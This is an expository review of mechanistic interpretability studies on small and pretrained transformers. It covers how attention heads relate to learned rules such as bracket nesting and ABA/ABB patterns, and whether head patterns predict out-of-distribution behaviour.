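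When the model had to answer with only a 1 or a 0, however, it memorised the training data and did no better than guessing on new examples, even with six layers of eight heads and 150,000 examples. On an earlier version of the data, a small model did succeed without writing the steps, but it had learned to count the different letters in the input. This worked because negative examples contained one more distinct letter than positive ones. A head that helped with the counting would have correlated with logical validity without detecting any implications. A model trained on the same earlier data to write out the steps behaved much like the step-writing model described above.

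### Whether the two conclusions conflict

The two papers give opposite verdicts on what small transformers learn from chains of implications, but they trained and tested their models differently.

| | Pirozelli and Cozman | Maltoni and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Required output | True or False | Every step, then 1 or 0 |
| New examples of the same kind | Over 99% | About 100% |
| A letter absent from training | Up to 93% | Not tested |
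| Longer chains than in training | Not tested | Not tested |
| Heads disabled | Yes | No |

The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Models that had to give only a final answer memorised the training data, both on Pirozelli and Cozman's three-step problems and on Maltoni and Ferrara's chains of up to five steps. Writing out the steps makes the problem easier because each step then requires only one search and the model can read the previous step's result.

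Some transformers can still take several steps internally. Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a six-layer model to write the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The model has to find the whole path before it can write the first branch, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Following an earlier study, they explain that the model uses induction heads to work backwards from the leaf, one link per layer. Training on full paths seems to have helped because the last parts of a path are easy and the model could learn those first. When the model only had to output whether the leaf was reachable, accuracy stayed around 50–60% once they removed an accidental cue from the data.

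The papers also apply different standards for having learned the rule. Pirozelli and Cozman expect a model to handle an unfamiliar letter and longer problems. Maltoni and Ferrara accept near-perfect accuracy on new examples and a mechanism that they can explain. Pirozelli and Cozman's two-step models already meet the accuracy requirement of this looser standard. It is still unclear whether Maltoni and Ferrara's model would meet the stricter one. Its search relies on the left and right sides being at fixed positions, so it might well fail if the implications were written differently. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which a model trains on one logical form and then has to handle four equivalent ones.

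Other work suggests that writing out steps helps models solve longer problems only under some conditions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps also solved longer ones. But in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model trained on two-step problems padded its reasoning to two steps even when one was enough.

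Leaving out a pair of letters, such as c→v, would be a better test than leaving out a single letter. Pirozelli and Cozman's training data contains each of the 650 possible implications about 8,300 times on average, so their results don't show whether a head has learned to detect c→v or matches any letter with its other occurrence. If the model never saw c→v in training but saw both letters in other implications, only the matching head should still work. Maltoni and Ferrara's model would probably pass, since its heads appear to match letters. For Pirozelli and Cozman's models, the test data should also include chains of other lengths, so that measuring an arbitrary chain no longer gives the right answer.

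## Bracket rules in 270 small classifiers

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers from scratch on strings of brackets that fit two rules equally well, then tested which rule each model followed when the two disagreed. The ambiguity was deliberate, whereas some models in the experiments above could use a shortcut only because of an oversight in the data. With so many models, the researchers could check whether those with a particular kind of attention head tended to follow a particular rule. When they disabled those heads, some models followed the rule more closely.

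### Two rules that agree on the training data

Each model reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and answers True or False. Under the equal-count rule, a string is True if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket.

To check the nested rule, read from left to right and keep a running count called the depth. Add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing bracket. A string is nested if the depth never falls below 0 and ends at 0. Here is one string worked through:

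| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so it is True under the equal-count rule. But the depth is −1 at positions 3 and 5, so it is False under the nested rule.

The models never saw a string like this in training. Half of their 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get every answer right with either rule. Its architecture, the training settings and chance determined which one it learned.

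To find out which rule each model had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. These strings are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. They are all False under the nested rule and True under the equal-count rule. Li and colleagues counted False as correct, so a model that follows the nested rule perfectly scores 100% and one that only counts brackets scores 0%.

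### What the models learned

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small during training. Li and colleagues trained 15 copies for each of the 18 combinations, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. The largest models had about 153,000 parameters. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution as the training data.

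The models' out-of-distribution answers differed widely. Li and colleagues plotted the models by these answers and found an equal-count cluster, a nested cluster and a small third cluster. Sixty-six models, 61 of them with one layer, answered True to every string. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three scored 100%. The third cluster was 18 one-layer models, which answered True if the first symbol was an opening bracket. They scored about 55% because removing the nested strings, which all start with an opening bracket, leaves slightly more strings that start with a closing bracket than with an opening one.

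The clusters are looser than Li and colleagues' interpretation implies. They see the clusters as support for the view that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. But the three groups above cover only 112 of the 270 models, and only 53% of all models settled below 20% or above 80% during training. Scores for three-layer models varied especially widely.

The first-symbol cluster is puzzling because that heuristic would misclassify half of the False training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Two findings support this explanation. One-layer models often passed through a phase with the same 55% score, and the heuristic never persisted under weight decay. But the models may not need to suppress anything if they answer True when the counts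 are equal *and* the first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule is correct for every training string. In the out-of-distribution test the counts are always equal, so the first symbol alone would decide the answer.

Depth and weight decay strongly affected which rule a model learned. All one-layer models with weight decay learned the equal-count rule, while all two-layer models with the strongest weight decay leaned towards the nested rule. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the data moved a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

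### Heads that track depth

The models output their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how much attention each head puts on each bracket from this marker. They call a bracket a violation if the depth there is below 0. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more weight than every non-violating bracket, or if it gives every violation less. In the string above, positions 3 and 5 would both need more weight than positions 1, 2, 4 and 6, or both need less.

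A head counts as hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Almost all hierarchical heads are one of two types. A negative-depth detector, which the revised version of the paper calls a violation-detecting head, always favours violations. A sign-matching head favours violations if the string ends at a depth below 0, and the other brackets if it ends at 0 or above. The table shows which positions each type favours.

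| String | Final depth | Negative-depth detector | Sign-matching head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ) ) | −2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| ) ( ( ( | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| ) ( | 0 | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |

No head in the first layer of any model was hierarchical. This makes sense, because a head can't favour brackets by depth until an earlier layer has counted the brackets before each position.

On in-distribution strings, about 90 of the 270 models had at least one hierarchical head. Of these models, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only negative-depth detectors, 8% had both and 2% had neither type.

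In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that 23% of the hierarchical heads no longer met the 80% criterion on the out-of-distribution strings, and 25% of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations, which made them negative-depth detectors. No detector switched in the other direction. They conclude that it would be hard to describe any mechanism in a way that holds for new kinds of data.

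The training data allows this switch. Every training string with equal counts is nested, so a training string that contains a violation never ends at depth 0. The first two strings in the table could occur in training, but the third could not. A head that matches the sign perfectly in training could therefore treat a final depth of 0 either way.

### Predicting the rule from the heads

Li and colleagues used the match to predict that a model with a hierarchical head on in-distribution strings will follow the nested rule on out-of-distribution ones. They counted a model as following the rule if it scored above 50%. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, and 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

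The published figures imply that about 70% of these 180 models followed the nested rule by this lenient standard, so the baseline for the 96% is 70%, not 50%. Nearly half of the models without a hierarchical head also followed the rule, by the same figures. Finding such a head is therefore good evidence that a model follows the nested rule, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

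A stricter test measured how well different kinds of information rank models that the predictor hasn't seen. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen nested model ranks above a randomly chosen non-nested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues first held out models at random, then held out all 30 models with a particular number of layers and level of weight decay.

| Information used | Random models held out | Whole setting held out |
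|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone predicted the rule better than the heads did when the predictor had been trained on models with the same settings, but the heads helped when the setting was new. The right-hand column is also the fairer test because it leaves out the one-layer models, which never learn the nested rule and never have hierarchical heads.

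The general statistics included the largest attention weight and how much attention went to the last tenth of the string. They don't use depth, but they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. So the models' attention contains information about the rule, and a researcher can use that information without knowing which heads track violations.

### Heads that work against the rule

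To test whether the models depend on these attention patterns, Li and colleagues disabled every head by making it attend equally to all the tokens it can read, the method Kovaleva and colleagues used on BERT heads. Even then, a model could in principle apply the nested rule. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proved that two-layer transformers can handle a related bracket task with uniform attention. They also found that trained models that did well on the task typically lacked the attention patterns earlier researchers had expected.

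The effect of the ablation depended on how a model's heads behaved on the out-of-distribution strings. Afterwards, models with negative-depth detectors followed the nested rule less closely, while those with sign-matching heads followed it more closely, although both types of head were about equally correlated with the rule. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern, and again, with smaller effects, when they disabled one head at a time.

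After the ablation, accuracy on in-distribution strings, half of which are True, fell by only 0.6% on average, so the models must still have answered True to most nested strings. This suggests that the ablation doesn't simply make them answer False more often, which would raise their scores on this test because False is always the right answer.

The example string suggests how a sign-matching head could do harm. Two of its six brackets are violations, so uniform attention gives them a third of the weight that goes to brackets. A sign-matching head gives each of them less weight than any other bracket, which makes the violations harder to detect. Training wouldn't correct this, because every training string with a violation also has unequal counts, which are enough to make it False. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning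 the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar data.

The result is limited because the heads that predict the rule and the heads that suppress it were classified on different strings. The predictions use heads that are hierarchical on in-distribution strings. In the first version of the paper, 74 models had only sign-matching heads by that standard, and ablation tended to lower their nested scores. The suppression appears in the 40 models that had only sign-matching heads on the out-of-distribution strings, where the heads correlate with the rule but work against it. For most of the heads used in the advance predictions, the ablation results agree with the correlation.

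#### Familiar data can hide the effect

Ablation had close to no effect on in-distribution accuracy in nearly all the models, so a researcher who had only in-distribution strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly matter. Across models, the effect of ablation on in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24 with its effect on out-of-distribution accuracy, perhaps partly because the in-distribution effects varied so little.

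Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on unfamiliar ones. The equal-count rule could be such a backup. It gives the right answer for every in-distribution string. Uniform attention also suits it, since an average over all brackets shows whether one kind outnumbers the other.

Other research found much more consistent results across repeated samples of the same kind of data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranked a model's 144 heads by how much removing each one affected a copying task, and the ranking on new examples of the task correlated at 0.974 with the original. Repeating an ablation on more data of the same kind may therefore make the result look more general than it is.

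#### Heads that lower what they attend to

Researchers had already found heads that push a model's predictions away from what they track. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the pretrained GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

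So a head can attend strongly to a word and make it less likely to be the output. But this head improves the model's predictions overall, while the sign-matching heads make the bracket models worse at the nested rule.

#### A second population, trained on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model has to move "does" to the front. It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause, which are always the same word in the training data. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question begins with "Does" but the simpler first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't".

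In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of the in-distribution sentences. Of these models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on the new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so models with such a head were only slightly more likely than average to follow the rule. One reason may be that the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in the sentences used to identify the heads, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also meet the criterion.

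Ablating these heads changed the average score on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

### Whether prediction is a form of understanding

Kadem and Zheng rely on interventions to test an interpretation, but Li and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge it by whether it predicts what a model does with new inputs. They made this argument in the title of a 2024 workshop version of their study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

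Li and colleagues draw part of their case from other sciences. Geneticists learn a lot from correlations, for example by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Interventions can mislead them, because editing one gene may disturb unrelated processes. Li and colleagues think ablating part of a neural network carries a similar risk.

They also appeal to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and needn't describe what is really there. Realists, by contrast, hold that successful theories describe real things, such as quarks. For an instrumentalist, "the model represents nesting" is a useful description if it predicts the model's answers, even if no head implements nesting. The practical benefit would be a warning about the conditions in which a model is likely to fail.

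This is a reasonable goal, and the weak link between the two ablation effects is a good argument against relying on familiar data alone. But a prediction of this kind doesn't show how to change the model. If someone tried to make the bracket models follow the nested rule by strengthening every head that correlated with it, some of the models would get worse.

The more serious objection is that the method needs a population of models trained alike. Li and colleagues showed that hierarchical heads predict the nested rule by testing 180 multi-layer models on strings that separate the rules. A developer with one large model has no such population, and anyone who already has the right test strings can test the model on them directly. The method is most useful if a link between heads and rules found in some models carries over to others. In the bracket experiment it partly did, with a score of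 0.73 for settings the predictor hadn't seen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold for real-world models, and that individual heads may matter less in larger models.

Retrained copies of a larger model may also have rather different heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small language-model designs, changing only the random seed. They matched each head with the one that had the most similar attention in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least consistent, and weight decay made heads more consistent in the deeper models. This is a smaller problem for Li and colleagues than for studies that describe particular heads, because Li and colleagues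 predict only that a model has a head of the right type somewhere.

#### Causal features as predictors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with a single pretrained and instruction-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they didn't need a population of models. They predicted which of the model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. Interventions had already shown where the model stores the intermediate results of this comparison.

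To predict whether an answer is correct, Huang and colleagues copied the stored result into runs on other questions and checked whether the outputs changed as the comparison requires. They compared this causal method with a simple classifier trained on the model's vector at the last token of the prompt. The classifier did better on familiar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.627 and the causal method's only to 0.856. The causal method did best in eight of ten such tests.

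The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues show that a pattern can predict behaviour without contributing to it, while Huang and colleagues show that features with a causal role tend to predict better when the data changes. Li and colleagues also predict which rule a model follows, whereas Huang and colleagues predict which answers it gets right. The results of Huang and colleagues are more relevant to someone with one model and a task whose mechanism is already known.

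A recent test on language models was less encouraging for both approaches. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Causal Head Gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) start with a head's effect and don't need to know what it attends to, whereas Li and colleagues began with an attention pattern and then tested its effect. Nam, Conklin and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate *g* between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. They then keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible.

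A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 (giving *g*⁺) and once with a slight push towards 0 (giving *g*⁻). The push moves the gate of an irrelevant head but has little effect on the gate of a head that matters.

| Role | *g*⁺ | *g*⁻ | Score for the role | Expected effect of ablation |
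|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | *g*⁻ | The model gets worse |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − *g*⁺ | The model gets better |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | *g*⁺ × (1 − *g*⁻) | Little change |

For example, a head with *g*⁺ = 0.95 and *g*⁻ = 0.05 scores 0.05 for facilitating, 0.05 for interfering and about 0.90 for irrelevant.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one also instruction-tuned. Switching heads on and off had the effects the scores predicted. On syntax and common-sense questions, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating and more than 60% were irrelevant. On mathematics, 53% were facilitating.

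However, repeating the fit with a different random seed often changed the roles. The table gives the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5 for a role in all ten fits, and the percentage that did so in at least one.

| Task | Facilitating, all fits | Facilitating, any fit | Interfering, all fits | Interfering, any fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
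| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

On syntax, the two "any fit" figures sum to more than 100%, so at least a quarter of the heads facilitated in one fit and interfered in another. Nam and colleagues infer that the model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Labels from a single fit are therefore unreliable. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the three roles to correct overconfident errors in language models.

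A facilitating head may also be useful for many tasks. In the copying experiment described above, removing the five most important heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* subtracted the effect of removing the same heads on an arithmetic task. The remaining 0.139 nats was within the range for random heads, so the evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weak.

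Nam and colleagues acknowledge that gating identifies which heads matter but not what they compute, and they propose using it alongside methods that test a specific hypothesis. They also developed a version that fits one set of gates to preserve the model's ability to follow a written instruction while removing its ability to infer the same task from examples, or the reverse. In one case, accuracy at forming plurals from examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy from an instruction fell from 98% to 0%.

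For the bracket models, the result would depend on which strings a researcher used to fit the gates. The sign-matching heads would probably look irrelevant on in-distribution strings, since removing them hardly changes accuracy on those strings. The researcher would need strings with equal counts but improper nesting to identify these heads as interfering. Properly nested strings would also be needed, because otherwise the gates could score perfectly by making the model always answer False.

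## Heads that separate the patterns ABA and ABB

In the bracket experiment, two rules gave the same answers throughout training, and only special test strings could distinguish them. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how pretrained language models complete the patterns ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. The items are random tokens, and the same tokens can fill either pattern, so the prompts themselves make it possible to distinguish a head that tracks particular tokens from one that tracks a token's role as A or B.

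### A prompt and two variants of it

Each prompt has two complete examples and a third that lacks its last item. The original prompt in the table comes from the paper. Both of its complete examples follow ABA, so "ks ixe" should continue with "ks".

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB variant | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
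| Swapped variant (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

Llama-3.1 70B, the main model in the study, completed 95% of such prompts correctly. Associations between particular tokens can't explain this, because the tokens are arbitrary.

In activation patching, a researcher copies a head's activity from a run on one of the variants into a run on the original prompt. In the ABB variant, each example ends with the same token as in the original, and the answer is still "ks". If the head carries only the token, patching from this variant should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should shift towards completing "ks ixe" as ABB, which gives "ixe". The patch can't simply have copied this answer from the variant, because "ixe" is wrong in both prompts.

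The swapped variant follows ABA like the original but has a different answer, so copying the head's activity from it should have an effect only if the head carries the token itself.

Yang and colleagues scored each patch by how far it moved the model towards the expected new answer:

$$s = (\ell^*_{\text{ixe}} - \ell^*_{\text{ks}}) - (\ell_{\text{ixe}} - \ell_{\text{ks}})$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's score in the ordinary run and $\ell^*$ its score in the patched run. Suppose "ks" scores 12 and "ixe" 9 in the ordinary run, and 11 and 10 after the patch. Then *s* is −1 − (−3) = 2. Patching the head has shifted the scores towards "ixe", although the model would still answer "ks".

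To exclude chance matches among the model's 5,120 heads, the researchers kept only those that passed a permutation test. The test was like the one for the kinship table, but it randomly swapped patched and unpatched values.

### The three types of head

Yang and colleagues propose that three types of head work in sequence. The table shows where each type should attend.

| Type of head | Layers | Position it works at | Attends to in ABA | Attends to in ABB |
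|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third item of an example | First item | Second item |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Third item of each example | Third item of each example |
| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | First item of the incomplete example | Second item of the incomplete example |

In the original prompt, a symbol abstraction head at the second "iac" finds the first "iac". It copies that token's position in the example, not the token itself, and this marks the second "iac" as an A. At the end of the prompt, a symbolic induction head collects the marks on the final "iac" and "ptest". Both are A, so it predicts another A. A retrieval head uses this prediction to find "ks" and copies it.

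Patching located heads of each type in roughly the expected layers, and their average attention largely matched the predictions for both patterns. But attention alone would not have identified them. Any head that attends to an earlier copy of the current token would fit the prediction for symbol abstraction heads. Symbolic induction heads should attend to the same positions under both patterns, so their attention weights would hardly correlate with the rule even though their outputs encode it.

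Yang and colleagues compared the heads' vectors across prompts that assign the same tokens to different roles, to find out what the vectors represent. They then correlated the similarities between vectors with two predictions, one that vectors for the same role are similar and the other that vectors for the same token are similar.

| Vector | Match with role | Match with token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction, value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
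| Symbol abstraction, output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction, output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval, query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval, output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

These results fit the proposal, but the keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit it less well. Under the proposal, the keys should represent tokens, so that the heads can attend from a token to its earlier copy. Instead, the keys matched roles (0.62) better than tokens (0.22).

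A simple classifier trained on the outputs of symbol abstraction or symbolic induction heads distinguished A from B with over 98% accuracy, even for tokens absent from its training data. The outputs therefore contain the role, A or B, in a form that doesn't depend on the token. Like the attention patterns and similarities, this is correlational evidence.

The causal evidence comes from patching and ablation. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to about zero. Removing random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, had this effect only after almost all heads were removed. They conclude that all three types are necessary and sufficient for the task. By "sufficient" they mean that changing a head's output shifts the answer in the predicted direction, not that the head can produce the answer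 by itself.

The paper doesn't report a control task for the ablations, so some of the removed heads may be important for almost any text, like the first-layer head in Ryu's study of GPT-2. The patching results are more specific to the rule, because the paired prompts contain the same tokens.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) provides causal evidence that the stages depend on each other. Wessel used function vectors, which summarise a task from examples and can make a model perform it without any. Yang and colleagues had found that these vectors come mostly from symbolic induction heads. Across heads, the function vector score correlated at 0.86 with the symbolic induction score, compared with 0.11 for ordinary induction, which matches repeated tokens. When Wessel added function vectors to prompts without examples, accuracy rose to as much as 86%, but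 this depended on an intact retrieval stage, as expected if retrieval heads use the output of symbolic induction heads.

### Whether ABA and ABB use the same heads

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other pretrained models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. All the models except the four versions of GPT-2 completed the patterns almost perfectly after ten examples and had all three types of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, but they had heads that passed the tests for the two later stages. So a head can pass the test for symbolic induction in a model that lacks most of the proposed mechanism.

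The researchers also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks. In the letter-string task, the model has to replace a letter with the next or previous one in the alphabet. In the verbal analogy task, it has to give a synonym or an antonym. For each task, they correlated the heads' scores for one rule with their scores for the other.

| Type of head | ABA and ABB | Next and previous letter | Synonym and antonym |
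|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Retrieval heads overlap most, which makes sense because copying a chosen item works much the same way under either rule. The correlations of about 0.5 for ABA and ABB mean that the two patterns share only some of their heads, although noise in thousands of scores near zero would also lower the correlations. For synonyms and antonyms, symbolic induction heads with high scores for one relation tended to have low or negative scores for the other. Yang and colleagues infer that the model uses the same general strategy for all three tasks, with some heads specialised for particular relations.

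For letter strings, the model has to change a letter as well as copy one. The feed-forward networks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads had appeared. The model seems to copy a letter first and then convert it into its neighbour in the alphabet, so the last step of the rule probably takes place outside the heads.

### A rule partly outside the heads

Small models trained only on ABA and ABB rely even less on heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of another, and the model had to supply the third.

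Using patching, Li and Webb identified three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer. These heads attended from the third token to its earlier copy, and their outputs were similar whenever the rule was the same, even when the tokens differed. The model applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the final position, not through symbolic induction or retrieval heads, which Li and Webb did not find.

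In a simplified picture of how this could work, the vector at the final position stores the A token along one set of directions and the B token along another, and the model's output depends only on the B directions. The vector can then stay as it is under ABB, but under ABA a rotation has to move the A token into the B directions.

Li and Webb tested for this change with simple classifiers. They trained a classifier on ABA prompts to detect whether the first of the two final tokens was the correct answer, then applied it to ABB prompts, and also did the reverse. Under ABA the correct token is the A, so the classifier could succeed in training by detecting either the token's role or whether it was the answer. Under ABB the correct token is the B, so these two methods give opposite results. In layers 0 to 4, the classifiers followed the role in 100% of cases. This fell to 71% in layer 5, 27%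 in layer 6 and 0% from layer 7 onwards, where they always followed the answer.

Three abstraction heads detect which rule applies, and the vector at the final position rotates over several layers to apply it. Li and Webb don't attribute this rotation to any particular heads or feed-forward networks. Matching heads to rules would therefore identify the abstraction heads but not show how the model uses their output. Li and Webb observed the rotation without altering it, so their evidence for it is correlational.

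They suggest that the missing types of head may develop only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Having only one example may also matter, because symbolic induction heads combine information from several.

### What makes the mechanism emerge

To find out when such models learn a general rule, Li and Webb tried to switch the rule inside them. They averaged the vectors at the example's third token over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages at the same position in new prompts, at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

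| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | Nearly 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |

Restricting the roles gives the most informative comparison. When each token appears only as an A or only as a B, a model can learn each token's role separately. All of these models got nearly every ordinary test prompt right, so the difference in their flip rates did not show up in their accuracy. The models trained on 200 prompts failed altogether on new prompts. The comparison between 2 and 10 rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules also use longer patterns.

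Li and Webb measured these flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. With only 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% at that point but rose sharply after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb infer that the model first relied on statistics of individual tokens and developed the general mechanism later. A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged, though it took longer to converge. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, also found that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template.

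The mechanism doesn't require attention. Li and Webb also trained a plain feed-forward network, which has no attention heads, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. This test was less specific because they had to change the network's entire internal state rather than one position. But it shows that a successful switch is evidence that a network has a general representation of the rule somewhere, not that a head carries it.

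### Heads that mix positions and symbols

The word "symbolic" has another meaning in work on attention heads. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head symbolic on a given input if its attention follows a token when the token moves, and positional if its attention stays at the same place whatever token is there.

To score a head, they swap two parts of the input. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the attention weights on the two places before and after the swap. The symbolic score is the same, except that it reverses the order of the original weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap:

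| Weights after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A head that mixes the positional and symbolic modes can therefore score fairly high on both. A head that always attends equally to everything gets a perfect score of 1 on both, and Urrutia and colleagues prove that no other head can.

They found a mixed head in layer 12 of the pretrained model Gemma-2-2b-it, using prompts that list people's favourite colours. Gemma encodes position by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, each pair at a different speed. A query-key score is the sum of the contributions from all pairs. In this head, slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically and faster ones positionally, so its scores combined both kinds of behaviour.

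Mixing positional and symbolic behavior can also be necessary. In one task, a symbol occurs twice and the model has to retrieve the number attached to its last occurrence. Urrutia and colleagues prove that in a simple one-layer model, neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can do this, though a head with two rotation speeds can.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in a 12-layer model trained from scratch with one head per layer. In the number task, each number is a count of how many places to go back. In the letter task, each pair of letters points to an earlier pair. On both tasks, accuracy peaked only once the relevant heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The number task required both types of head, while the letter task required only symbolic heads.

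The two papers are compatible, because each step in the number and letter tasks requires only one mode. The 2026 study is also limited to one head per layer, and the paper notes that larger models may distribute a computation over several heads. Its evidence that pure heads matter is mostly that purity and accuracy coincide in time, since the study didn't disable any heads.

The distinction affects how well a model handles longer inputs. After training on sequences of 17 tokens, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely generalized to longer sequences.

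### Whether role tracking is symbolic

By this definition, two of the three types of head in Llama would probably count as positional. If "ks" and "ixe" swap places in an ABA prompt, a retrieval head should still attend to the first item, whichever token is there, and symbolic induction heads should still attend to the third items. Only symbol abstraction heads, which attend to the earlier copy of a token wherever it is, would count as symbolic.

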